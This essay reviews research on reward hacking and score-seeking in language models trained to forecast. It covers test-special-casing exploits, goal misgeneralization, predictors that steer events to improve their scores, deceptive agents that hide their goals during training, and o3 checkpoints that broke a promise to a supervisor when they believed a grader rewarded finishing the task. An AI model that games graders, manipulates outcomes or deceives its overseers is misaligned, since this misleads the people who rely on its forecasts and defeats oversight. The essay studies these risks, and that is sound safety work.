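In most of these experiments, the agent failed only in situations that were absent from training. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) asked whether a model could learn the wrong lesson even when the test problems came from the same source as the training problems and every training example ended in a correct answer. Turner had suggested the idea, and the experiment supports his account of reward.

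Azarbal and colleagues used programming problems that showed the model the tests its code should pass, and they made one test wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test required the answer 20 instead of 0 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. To pass every test, the model would have to write an exception for that input. They counted such an exception as a hack, and counted code that solved the stated problem as correct even though it failed the faulty test.

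Azarbal and colleagues first instructed GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant writing exceptions, and warned it that it would otherwise get no reward. With this instruction, 28% of its solutions were hacks. They then sampled ten solutions to each problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks, using a second model as judge and checking the results by hand. This left 146 examples. Finally, they trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the instruction, so that it learned to give the same reasoning and honest code in response to an ordinary request.

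The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. A control copy, trained on honest solutions with the instruction left in the prompt, hacked less often than it had before training.

Azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase to the reasoning that came before the honest code. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model noticed the faulty test, considered writing an exception to pass it, and then wrote the correct code. Training on that example made the model more likely to write the correct code, but also more likely to consider an exception, which it might then write on another problem.

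Azarbal and colleagues also considered whether the hacking tendency had passed to the trained model through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from subtle patterns in text that have no visible connection with it. Other research has found that this works mainly between copies of the same model, so they trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. GPT-4o then hacked more often, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked at high rates, hacked less often. But every model hacked more than a copy trained with the instruction left in, so subliminal learning between identical models can't be the whole explanation.

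A more direct test would remove the reasoning and train only on the code. Several readers suggested this, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that it would be valuable. Without it, the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. One reader also distinguished a model's written reasoning from its internal computations. Training makes the written reasoning more likely, but it could do so by strengthening different computations from those that originally produced the text. Turner's theory is about the computations, so the experiment supports it only indirectly.

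Azarbal and colleagues tested only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. They say the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. A reader of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* also questioned whether training and testing matched, because the researchers had filtered hacks out of one but not the other.

A forecaster might similarly reason that the resolver will probably count an ambiguous event as a yes, or that a more extreme probability would score better, but still report its honest probability. If that forecast scores well, GRPO reinforces the reasoning along with the number. But most of the forecasting projects train a model on the same prompt it answered. The control did the same, and its hacking fell. A closer parallel would be a developer who tells one model to optimize its Brier score, keeps its best forecasts, and trains another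 model on them without that instruction. The second model might learn to think about its score even though every forecast it learned from was honest.

### What earlier training leaves behind

A reward without a loophole does not always teach a model to exploit its grader. *Steering RL Training* describes an experiment in which a small model was trained with reinforcement learning on programming problems, with a loophole that let it define the function that checked its answers. On evaluation problems, this model exploited the loophole about 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, it gave a correct answer but also tried to replace the check. A copy trained without the loophole exploited it about 0% of the time, as did the original model before this training. Since the model started without this habit, the result doesn't show whether training without the loophole would remove it.

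Many models that developers train to forecast have already been through reinforcement learning on other tasks. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) examined the effects of such training by comparing four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was the first after further training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. They gave each model eight tasks in which it could score well by doing something its users didn't want. In one, the model read in its prompt that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong answer. In another, a customer service model could avoid a bad rating by not sending its feedback link to an angry customer.

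In all four pairs, the model with more training exploited the tasks more often, with relative increases ranging from 32% to 170%. The 32% increase came from a pair whose less-trained model had already learned from the reasoning of other trained models, and the next smallest increase was 56%. Exploitation rose by an average of 301% on the programming tasks and 43% on the others. The training had covered mathematics and programming, so the 43% figure is probably a better guide to what might carry over to forecasting.

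Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell how much of the increase came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that training produced. A flawed reward could explain the exploits but not necessarily the style of reasoning, which might resemble what happened in the experiment by Azarbal and colleagues. Differences in ability also complicate the comparison, because some of the earlier models struggled to make progress on the harder tasks and so had less opportunity to exploit them.

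Model families also differ in how readily they carry exploits from one task to another. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 ways to exploit a programming test, then tested them on 13 other ways. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to find exploits when told to look for them, each finding about 35%. When the prompt didn't ask for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B still used them in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%.

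EleutherAI had first tried to produce the behaviour in smaller Qwen 3 models by rewarding it directly. The models learned it very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. So rewarding an unwanted behaviour doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it quickly.

Forecasting projects have trained models from both families. Turtel and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, which EleutherAI also fine-tuned, and Mantic used gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of GPT-OSS 20B. If both starting models had already learned to exploit faulty tests, EleutherAI's result would give more reason for concern about Mantic's model. But EleutherAI studied programming exploits after deliberate fine-tuning, and nobody has tested whether either forecasting model started with such a tendency or applied it to forecasts.

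### Whether a score is like the coin

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites CoinRun as an example of a model doing the right thing for the wrong reason, then directly measures whether language models seek reward. In CoinRun, getting the coin, reaching the wall and running right all coincided during training. Forecasting is similar because reporting an honest probability, predicting what the resolver recorded and getting a good score normally coincide on resolved questions.

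The parallel is less alarming once we see that the score corresponds to the coin, since each is what earns the reward. Running right was a reliable way to get the coin, just as estimating a probability and reporting it is a reliable way to get a good score. The CoinRun agent learned to run right and largely disregarded the coin. A forecaster that learned in the same way would report its probability estimates and disregard its score, as its developers want.

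CoinRun shows that reward alone doesn't determine the learned goal, but it gives no reason to think that the goal will be being scored correct. To predict whether it will be, we need to know which goal would be easier for a language model to learn.

When a model is trained only on forecasting, reporting the probability looks easier than seeking a high score. A score-seeking model also has to estimate the probability, because its best report depends on it, and must then work out what the grader rewards. That extra step doesn't improve the score when the grader uses a proper scoring rule and the outcome is fixed. The model also reads a great deal about the event in each episode, whereas its score normally arrives only after it finishes writing and never appears in the text it reads. Similarly, the CoinRun agent could start running to the right as soon as a level began, while the coin mattered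 only at the end.

But a language model, unlike the CoinRun agent, has already learned the concept of a score before reinforcement learning begins. A model trained on mathematics, programming and forecasting might also learn the single goal of getting a good score more easily than a separate goal for each task. A prompt that explains how the forecast will be scored also puts the idea of a score in the model's input. These considerations make score-seeking more likely in a model with extensive earlier training than in one trained only to forecast. No experiment has compared how easily a language model learns the two goals, so the size of this difference is a guess.

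To separate the goals in training, a developer would need questions on which a score-seeker does worse than a plain forecaster, the equivalent of moving the coin in CoinRun. The table gives the expected Brier loss of three models on an event with a 60% chance, with the two kinds of score-seeker in the last two columns.

| Training question | Plain forecaster | Tries to please the grader | Wants to match the resolution |
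|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resolved question | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Resolver's known errors raise the chance of a recorded yes to 80% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Model can raise the event's chance to 90% before it resolves | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Prompt falsely says that the grader wants an answer of 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Adding questions with predictable resolver errors would make matters worse, because a score-seeker would learn to report 0.8 and get more reward than a plain forecaster. Questions whose outcomes the model could influence would be worse still. Moving the coin worked because the reward moved with it, so the agent was still rewarded for what the researchers wanted. In forecasting, the reward always depends on the score, so it favours a score-seeker whenever a report other than the honest probability would score better.

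The false statement about the grader is the exception. A model that follows it and reports 0.9 loses reward on average, so training would make the model less inclined to follow such statements. But the training signal would be much noisier than in CoinRun. An agent that missed a displaced coin never got the reward, whereas a report of 0.9 on the 60% question still scores better than the honest one six times out of ten. Including 2% of such questions might therefore have much less effect than displacing the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels did. The model might also learn only to disregard statements about graders in prompts, while still pursuing a good score under the actual scoring rule. And the training would not correct a model whose goal is to match the resolution, because that model would have ignored the statement anyway.

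*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a more systematic way to find informative training situations. When situations that separate a wrong goal from the right one are rare, an agent with the wrong goal can still earn nearly the highest possible average reward. The method therefore focuses training on situations where the agent has high regret, meaning it earns much less than it could have. Under idealized conditions, this guarantees protection against goal misgeneralization. In experiments, current versions of the method did better than ordinary training but still sometimes failed.

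In CoinRun, such a method would concentrate on levels with displaced coins, where an agent that runs right earns nothing. It would help much less in forecasting, because a score-seeker that understands its grader already gives the forecast with the best expected score on every resolved question. Its regret is no higher than a plain forecaster's, and is lower on questions where the resolver makes predictable errors. Searching for harder or stranger resolved questions therefore wouldn't expose the score-seeker unless the developer also changed what the reward measures.

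The same difference would make a wrong goal harder for a developer to notice in a forecaster after training. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization partly by low reward in the new situation, and anyone watching CoinRun could see the agent run past the coin. A forecaster that influenced an event to make its forecast come true would have a lower Brier loss than an honest one, so it would seem to have improved by the developer's usual measure.

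## The Predict-O-Matic thought experiment and the debate over accuracy-seeking predictors

Several years before developers trained language models on Polymarket questions, alignment researchers were arguing about predictors that improve their scores by steering events. Much of the argument grew out of *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 short story by the researcher Abram Demski. In it, the people around a new prediction machine try to work out whether a system built only to be accurate will interfere with the world it predicts.

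An intern raises the first worry. People will act on the machine's answers, so on some questions any of several predictions would come true if the machine announced it. If it chooses among them by accuracy, it will favour futures that are easy to predict. The narrator thinks of George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, which here would happen only because it is "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

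A mathematician points out that the learning algorithm only makes the machine's outputs more like past observations, and doesn't look for answers with good results. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where a trader who can change an outcome has reason to bet on something unlikely and then bring it about. If parts of the machine compete like traders, they might gain by making events more surprising. Near the end, one such part becomes the narrator, "a large cluster of connections which thinks strategically". The algorithm keeps this cluster because the useful information it provides outweighs the errors it introduces for its own ends.

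Demski endorsed none of these views. He wrote afterwards that he was very uncertain about all of it, and that he partly meant the ending to suggest that nobody had got it right.

*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* collects cases where some of the story's problems already occur with human forecasters. It includes a mathematical result that a pollster can always find an election prediction that will prove correct after publication without changing the winner, though other predictions may also prove correct and change the winner. In 2014, forecasters warned of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 if nobody intervened. Their forecast proved far too high, partly because it helped prompt the international response, which a forecaster who cared only about accuracy would have had reason to regret.

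Another case comes from ReplicationMarkets, a project in which people predicted whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Because those results would take a long time, the organizers also paid participants according to an estimate computed from everyone's forecasts. In one round, they discovered a coordinated attack that accounted for about a third of the submissions. The attackers wanted the prizes before anyone scored them, so the case shows how people who already seek a high score can exploit a scoring system, but not whether being scored would make a forecaster start seeking one.

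### Learning from the answer and learning from the score

In his later commentary, Demski treated the difference between supervised and reinforcement learning as critical. In supervised learning, the feedback is the output the system should have given, and the update moves the system towards one that would have given it. Reinforcement learning provides only a score for the action taken. Demski called supervised learning of this kind imitative learning and thought it much narrower than learning to make decisions.

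The two kinds of learning can give different results when a forecast affects the event. Suppose a forecast of r gives a fundraising campaign a chance f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r of reaching its target, because donors prefer campaigns that look likely to succeed. An imitative learner moves its forecast a little towards 1 after each success and towards 0 after each failure. At a forecast of 0.5, campaigns succeed 55% of the time, so the forecast drifts up. At 0.8, they succeed 70% of the time, so the forecast drifts down. It settles at 0.6, where it equals the success rate and the expected Brier loss is 0.24.

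A reinforcement learner that tries different reports and keeps the ones that score best will instead end up reporting 1, because with this f the expected loss is 0.3 − 0.1r, which falls as the report rises. It will announce that success is certain, campaigns will succeed 80% of the time, and its loss will be 0.20. It has learned to exaggerate because exaggeration influences donors. The slope derived earlier for a forecast that affects its event has two terms. The imitative update follows only 2(r − f(r)), which draws the report towards the true chance. Reinforcement learning also follows f′(r)(1 − 2r), which rewards influence.

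Most of the language models described above learned to forecast by reinforcement learning, which, by Demski's distinction, can reward a predictor for influencing outcomes. Training on resolved questions gives no such reward, but only because the outcomes are already fixed and f′ is therefore zero. If a developer started training on live questions and people acted on the forecasts, a reinforcement learner would be rewarded for influence, unlike an imitative learner.

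Imitative learning can still influence events by accident. Vanessa Kosoy gives an example in the comments on John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), a reply to the story. Suppose that when the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B happens 1% of the time, but when it predicts B, B always happens. Without accounting for any effect of its predictions, the machine estimates how often each outcome occurs and draws its next prediction from those estimates. If it predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so its estimate for B rises and it predicts B more often. Eventually it always predicts B, the more predictable outcome, although no step in the procedure aims at predictability.

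Demski expected such feedback to make some predictions self-fulfilling, just as announcing a fashion can make it popular, and others self-defeating. He also thought the predictions might cycle or wander without settling. A plain forecaster may therefore change the world, but it has no reason to look for ways to do so.

### A score that the answer cannot reach

The idea of removing the incentive by controlling who sees the machine's answers predates current forecasting projects. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) considered an oracle, a system that only answers questions. During training, only an automated program would see the oracle's answer, and it would measure how far the answer was from a correct label. Dai argued that if the label was produced independently of the answer, the oracle could not gain from a self-confirming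 prediction or from tampering with its score.

Turner objected in the comments that the program and the labels are part of the physical world, so a capable enough system might reach them. Even if the scorer were hard to hack, he argued, people would still be running a system that was looking for ways to hurt them. Christiano replied that gradient descent would not optimize for hacking the scorer, so the danger had to come from whatever goal the system acquired in training. He found it hard to see how anyone could study the two problems separately.

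Dai then considered two possibilities for that goal. The model might try to minimize the real distance between its answer and the label, or the number that the program computes. Models with either goal would behave identically in every training episode without tampering, so a developer could not tell from those episodes which goal training had produced. Dai at first thought a model that minimizes the real distance would be safe, but he noticed that it too could do better by changing the label, if it ever found a way. The developer would need a model that minimizes its loss while "pretending that it has no causal influence on the training label", which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

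That conclusion applies to systems that choose their answers to reduce the loss. A plain forecaster does not need such a pretence. Dai's reasoning therefore makes it important that training on resolved questions produces a plain forecaster, but does not guarantee that this will happen.

Dai later noted that he had changed his mind about his original claim. He still saw differences between supervised and reinforcement learning that mattered for safety, including that a supervised loss is typically simpler to compute than a reward. By that standard, forecasting with a Brier reward looks more like supervised learning than like most reinforcement learning. A reward is less simple to compute when it depends on another model's judgement of an open-ended answer, as OpenForecaster's does.

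### What training tends to find

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, told Demski that the story's characters were all discussing asymptotic performance, meaning what would score best if training continued without limit. He said they were ignoring inductive bias, a learning procedure's tendency to find some kinds of solution more readily than others. A strategic system could emerge inside the predictor because the learner finds such systems easily, even if the training objective never favours them over simpler predictors. Demski agreed.

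This worry about predictors is a case of goal misgeneralization, and it was raised before the CoinRun experiments. A plain forecaster and a score-seeker can earn the same reward on resolved questions, so the result of training depends on which one training finds first.

Maxwell thought that a prediction machine would be harmless by default. If its training data described the machine, he expected it to learn those facts as it would learn facts about any other object, without recognizing that they were about itself. Such a predictor might make self-fulfilling prophecies by chance, but it would not search for them, because it would not connect the report it was about to make with the report that people would read.

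Hubinger answered that a predictor of this kind has to store its own way of making predictions twice, once in the machinery it uses and once in its picture of the world. A model that used the same machinery for both would be simpler, and machine learning tends to favour simple models. Maxwell replied that recognizing a similarity is different from recognizing oneself, and that most training data contains nothing about the system being trained. They did not settle the matter. Maxwell's reply has become weaker since then, because language models are trained on a lot of text about language models and their prompts often include a description of what they are.

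Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, narrowed the disagreement between the two main positions by distinguishing fixed datasets from live ones. He agreed that a predictor trained on a fixed set of situations and outcomes, and then frozen, would probably not look for self-fulfilling prophecies. But if developers let predictors make predictions during training and scored them on what happened next, those that accounted for their own influence would do better. The developers might think they were still doing ordinary supervised learning. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* describes a similar risk for systems trained to fill in missing data. If placed in an interactive environment, such a system may build those interactions into its model of the world and start giving manipulative answers.

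Training on resolved questions falls on the safer side of Finnveden's division, although he said only "probably". The remaining doubt is about goals that extend beyond a single episode. A commenter on Dai's post described an extreme learning rule that scrambles a model's parameters after any failure and leaves them alone after a success. If it ran for long enough, it would tend to keep models that also arrange to succeed in later episodes. Christiano replied that most algorithms in use roughly optimize the reward within each episode, and that only unusual designs ignore the boundaries between episodes. Hubinger accepted that ordinary training gives no incentive to care about later episodes, but thought that an agent that cares about them might still be simpler, because it would not have to learn the artificial boundary between episodes.

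### Two functions that a predictor might minimize

In a later online exchange, alignment researchers debated whether a good enough predictor would become a consequentialist, a system that considers a wide range of actions and takes whichever best serves its objective. One participant argued that it would. While working, a predictor constantly decides which inputs deserve attention, which line of thought to continue and when to stop and answer, and training shapes all these decisions to serve accuracy. If the system later became able to influence people or take over more computers, he argued, it would naturally use those abilities for accuracy too. He presented this view as a default assumption and said he was not confident in it.

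A critic replied that this confuses two different functions. Let P_m be the distribution of questions q and outcomes y that arises when people use a predictor m. Developers can collect those data and fit a new predictor μ to them. With the Brier loss, they then minimize

L_m(μ) = E_(q,y)∼P_m [(μ(q) − y)²]

The dangerous predictor would minimize something else, its loss on the outcomes that its own use brings about:

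L(μ) = L_μ(μ) = E_(q,y)∼P_μ [(μ(q) − y)²]

Changing μ changes only the predictions in the first function, but it changes both the predictions and the data in the second. To follow the gradient of L, developers would have to differentiate through P_μ, which means working out how the world would respond to a slightly different predictor. The critic pointed out that fitting a model to past observations never does this. In the fundraising example, repeatedly fitting new predictors with L_m leads to the accurate report of 0.6, while minimizing L leads to the exaggerated report of 1.

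Reinforcement learning complicates this reply because it can follow the gradient of L without a formula for how the world responds to a report. The learner tries different reports, and training reinforces those that score well once the outcomes are known. This is how the learner in the fundraising example came to exaggerate. For a forecaster trained this way, the critic's reply holds only because the outcomes were already settled.

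The critic also proposed a third function as a better description of what repeated fitting selects for:

L*(μ) = L_μ(μ) − min_m L_μ(m)

L* compares the predictor's loss with that of the best predictor anyone could have fitted to the same outcomes. A predictor therefore gains little by making the world easier to predict, because the best fitted predictor would also do better in that world. In the fundraising example, L* is (r − f(r))², which is zero for the accurate report of 0.6. The proponent argued that L* would also be zero if the predictor filled the world with noise until an event was as random as a coin toss, since no forecast could then improve on 0.5 and its loss of 0.25. The critic doubted that training would lead there, because while any pattern remained in the outcomes, each update would improve the predictor's account of that pattern and give it no credit for adding noise.

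Before they discussed noise, the proponent had said that he had in mind training on a fixed dataset that the predictor could not affect, as with resolved questions, rather than training on L. He feared that a capable system could work out how to influence outcomes the first time it had the opportunity, without practising during training.

The critic gave two answers to this. First, a model that predicts accurately in training could do anything once people used it. It could crash or display a picture of a paperclip, and its training loss would be the same, so anyone who expects it to start planning has to explain why training would produce that behaviour in particular. Second, before training could produce a planner that always detected whether it was in training, it would have to pass through imperfect planners that sometimes got this wrong. Those planners would distort a forecast during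 training to influence events and lose accuracy, and the next update would weaken them. The proponent thought this stage might never arrive, because a weak planner would not yet be able to manipulate anyone and a strong one would detect when it was in training and predict accurately then.

The critic is more convincing about what training rewards. The reply about imperfect planners is also reasonable, but it is limited because a model with false beliefs about its influence may lose those beliefs and keep the goal. The comparison with a crashing program is less persuasive for score-seeking. A habit of crashing after training would be an odd addition to a predictor, whereas a goal of being accurate could plausibly help produce good predictions in training. How often good predictions come from such a goal depends on inductive bias, and neither side had measurements.

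### Candidates for what a predictor is

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, examine the same uncertainty in language models that have only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. They list nine possible accounts of what such a model is doing and set aside four, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, because they doubt these would describe very capable models. They compare the other five by what each one tracks in the world, which they call its "camera", and how it turns that into an output.

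Three of the remaining candidates matter most for forecasting. The last column applies their descriptions to an open question that a forecast could influence.

| Candidate | What it tracks | How it chooses an output | Likely forecast on the open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the world | The source of its data, such as what certain websites show | Gives the most likely observation | Its estimate, whether or not it allows for the forecast's effect |
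| Agent minimizing its loss | What the training data would contain, supposing that it is in training | Picks the output with the lowest expected loss | An honest one, if it believes that outcomes in training are settled |
| Agent maximizing long-run accuracy | The questions it will receive over a long period and their correct answers | Picks the policy with the best total accuracy | Whichever one most improves its record, including by changing events |

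The model of the world corresponds to a plain forecaster. Hubinger and colleagues assume that it is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as good as possible and never makes one worse to make another easier. It would not turn the world into a supercomputer to predict better, unless it were predicting the actions of an agent that would.

The agent that minimizes its loss resembles a score-seeker that cares only about the current episode, but it always reasons as if it were in training, because outside training there is no training set for its answer to match. If it has learned that training questions are already resolved, it has no reason to influence a live event. This protection depends on that belief, so a developer who began training on live questions would remove it.

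Unlike a model that aims to be found correct on one question, the agent maximizing long-run accuracy may give a poor forecast now to improve its later ones. Reporting 0.9 for an event with a 60% chance adds 0.09 to the expected loss. But if that report made people predictable enough to lower the expected loss on each of ten later questions from 0.24 to 0.22, the agent's total expected loss would fall by 0.11. Hubinger and colleagues note that such a model might also deceive its developers.

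### Why prediction looked like the easiest case

Hubinger and colleagues think that, of the safe and useful goals they know of, prediction is the easiest to give a model. They mainly fear a deceptive agent, which has an unrelated long-term goal and predicts well only so that training will not change that goal. They expect training to favour such an agent when the intended goal is complicated, because a deceptive agent can have a very simple goal and still work out during training what its developers want and do it. A goal such as satisfying human preferences is complicated even for a model that understands the world perfectly, because the goal must still specify whose preferences count and how to interpret them.

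In prediction, by contrast, nearly all the difficulty lies in understanding the world, which a deceptive agent must also do. Once a model has that understanding, the instruction to minimize prediction error adds almost no complexity. The intended goal can therefore be about as simple as the simplest goal a deceptive agent might have, which removes much of the deceptive agent's advantage. However, an honest predictor also needs some account of how the world produces its data. Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping this account simple by collecting data as straightforwardly as possible.

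They give two further reasons. First, knowing that it is a model in training only slightly improves a model's text predictions, so it may not learn this until late, and until then it cannot deceive anyone about it. Second, pretraining rewards each prediction separately and gives no direct incentive to plan for the long term. However, the people who write the text do plan, so a good predictor must be able to model planning, and training might later put that ability to other uses.

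The argument compares honest predictors with deceptive agents, and it counts an agent that minimizes its loss as an honest predictor. If minimizing a loss is an easy goal to learn because it is simple to specify, that simplicity favors the loss-minimizing agent at least as much as it favors a model of the world. So the argument gives some reason to doubt that a forecaster secretly wants something unrelated to forecasting, but little reason to think it won't want a good score.

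### From predicting text to earning a reward

Some of the reasoning also applies to reinforcement learning on forecasts. The Brier score is as simple an objective as the pretraining loss, and much simpler than human approval. Recorded outcomes are also about as simple a data source as a developer could choose, apart from odd rulings by whoever resolves the questions.

The two supporting reasons apply less well to a forecaster with search tools. In a comment on the post, Hubinger says that knowing its situation helps a model more in almost any kind of reinforcement learning, where it acts directly, than in pretraining. The forecaster benefits from knowing what its filter blocks and how many searches it has left, which is knowledge about its own training environment. Its reward also covers a whole episode, so a search that produces nothing useful by itself can earn reward by leading to a better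 forecast ten steps later. Training therefore encourages some planning, but only up to the final report.

Hubinger and colleagues hoped that a model trained on human approval would still predict text, but the text of a particular kind of author, such as a helpful assistant. They called this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and judged it plausible but uncertain. They described two ways it could fail. The model might need only the core of the machinery that models a helpful agent's planning, so training could discard the rest and let that core choose the model's actions. Or the right kind of author might be so complicated to specify that training more easily finds an agent that has a simple goal and works out what earns reward.

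For a forecaster, the author in question would weigh evidence well and state honest probabilities. Such an author is probably easier to specify than a helpful assistant, so the worry about complexity is smaller. The worry about discarded machinery remains, because a model rewarded only for forecasts no longer has to predict other kinds of text. Hubinger and colleagues also say that the main advantage in the reinforcement learning case is starting from a model that really is a predictor. Most of the forecasting projects gave up some of that advantage by starting from models that had already learned to reason through reinforcement learning, or from the outputs of such models.

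One remedy they suggest is to penalize moving too far from the original predictive model, as many developers already do in reinforcement learning. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025) proves that if the original model is an ideal Bayesian predictor of a trusted agent, this penalty does not reliably control an advanced reinforcement learner. Current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but the researchers trained a language model and found evidence that the result is plausibly relevant in practice.

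A more optimistic view is that a true predictor has no goals that training could misdirect. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* describes an ideal predictor with "no goals extending beyond immediate next token prediction" (a token is the small piece of text a model produces at each step). Such a predictor can write out a scheming character's plans without sharing the character's aims, as a novelist can. It cannot scheme itself, because pursuing any goal beyond prediction would require shifting some prediction away from the correct probabilities, which an ideal predictor never does.

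The essay's definition excludes fine-tuning that damages calibration, and it cites GPT-4, whose stated confidence on exam questions became less accurate after fine-tuning. The essay also suggests that a single reward given only occasionally may leave a model too much freedom in how to earn it. By assumption, it excludes questions on which several forecasts would each be correct if announced.

A forecasting reward partly addresses the concern about calibration, since a proper score rewards calibration directly and the model that Afifi and colleagues trained became better calibrated. But the score applies only to the final probability. Pretraining data provide a target for every token the model predicts, whereas the hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning and searches in a forecasting episode have no such targets. The model could reason about how to please the grader on every question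 and still report perfectly calibrated probabilities.

Calibration also gives no protection on the questions the essay sets aside. Suppose a bank has a 50% chance of failing if a respected forecaster says 50%, and a 95% chance if the forecaster says 95%, because depositors withdraw their money. Either forecast is accurate once announced. The expected loss is 0.25 for the first and 0.0475 for the second, so a score-seeker would announce the second, even though this makes the bank more likely to fail. Checking its forecasts against outcomes would reveal no error.

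## OpenAI's o3 checkpoints: measuring whether a model follows its grader

Accuracy doesn't distinguish a score-seeker from a plain forecaster, but changing what a model believes about its grader might. A score-seeker that comes to believe its grader rewards something different should change its behavior, while a model that ignores its grader should not. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, applies this test to checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are copies saved at different points in its training.

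They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The term is slightly broader than "score-seeker" because the grader can also be a test or a monitor outside training. It covers models that seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, but not a model that earns high reward by habit without considering the grader, like the agent that ran right in CoinRun.

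### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The easiest way to change a model's belief about its grader would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models may recognize this as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote the code the user wanted instead of the code the stated grader preferred. It may have been loyal to the user, or it may have been trying to please whoever was running the test.

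Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the belief through further training. They had a language model write thousands of blog posts, memos, news articles and academic papers set in a world where certain claims are true. Training on these documents, a technique called synthetic document finetuning, leads a model to absorb the claims much as it absorbed facts from its original training text. The documents describe what graders, users or managers prefer, but they never show an AI system acting on those preferences, because the model might copy that behavior.

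Most of the claims concern style choices in Python programming. A programmer can build a list with a compact comprehension or a longer loop, use single or double quotation marks, and catch errors or let the program fail. Neither option in each pair is more correct, so a model has little reason of its own to switch.

Early experiments, in which the documents described only one party's preferences, didn't work. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned that a fictional EU law required comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply and wrote comprehensions. A model whose only goal was to help users might likewise assume that they share the grader's taste.

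The solution was to set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and that users want loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The researchers matched the number and total length of the documents about each party. If G is the grader, D the opposing party, f a style and ¬f its alternative, the grader gap is

gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

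where R is the share of a copy's answers that use style f.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 50%. The gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users instead might use them in 50% and 80%, for a gap of −30. A model that used them in 80% of answers regardless of either party's preference would have a gap of zero. The gap would also be zero if the grader and the users had equal influence, so the formula shows which party has more influence but doesn't measure how much each has.

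A difference in percentages can hide a strong preference when a model already uses one style nearly all the time. Højmark and colleagues therefore report most results in log-odds, replacing each R with ln(R/(1 − R)) after a small correction that keeps the value finite at 0% and 100%. Without the correction, the gap between 50% and 80% is 1.39 in log-odds, while the gap between 95% and 99% is about 1.65, even though it is only four percentage points.

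### The gap over o3's training

The researchers tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to make o3 more capable and included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, which they expected to matter least to a model writing code. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, all three styles and both directions, then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

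On average, the grader's lead over each of the other three parties grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps among those three stayed near zero or changed comparatively little. The late o3 checkpoint was therefore more likely than the early one to write code in the style it had learned a grader preferred, even when it had also learned that users or the company wanted the opposite.

The estimated probability that the average gap had grown was 1.000, to three decimal places, for all three comparisons with the grader. That estimate accounts only for the noise from testing a limited number of answers, not for variation between training runs, and the data came from a single run of one model family. The pattern also varied between tasks. On short Python problems, the probability of an increase was at least 0.99 for every comparison with the grader. On coding tasks that included an ethical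 dilemma, the probability that the grader's lead over users had grown was only 0.171, so it more likely shrank.

The stable gaps between other parties suggest that o3 hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that later checkpoints made better use of the documents. If the early checkpoint already leaned slightly towards the grader, better use of the documents would strengthen that leaning, while gaps that started near zero could stay near zero.

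Højmark and colleagues examined this possibility. All the checkpoints answered direct questions about the documents accurately, but the later ones brought up the documents' claims more often while working. When the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the claims correctly, the grader's lead still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997. However, this left very little data, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten tasks added for the o3 tests. The filter may also be too strict, since thinking of the grader's preferences more readily could be part of following a grader.

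### Honesty that depends on the grader

The researchers repeated the experiment with honesty, since quotation marks are harmless. In an evaluation called Broken Promises Coding, the model can finish its task only with one editing tool, but to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swapped these two preferences. The table shows the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise.

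| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

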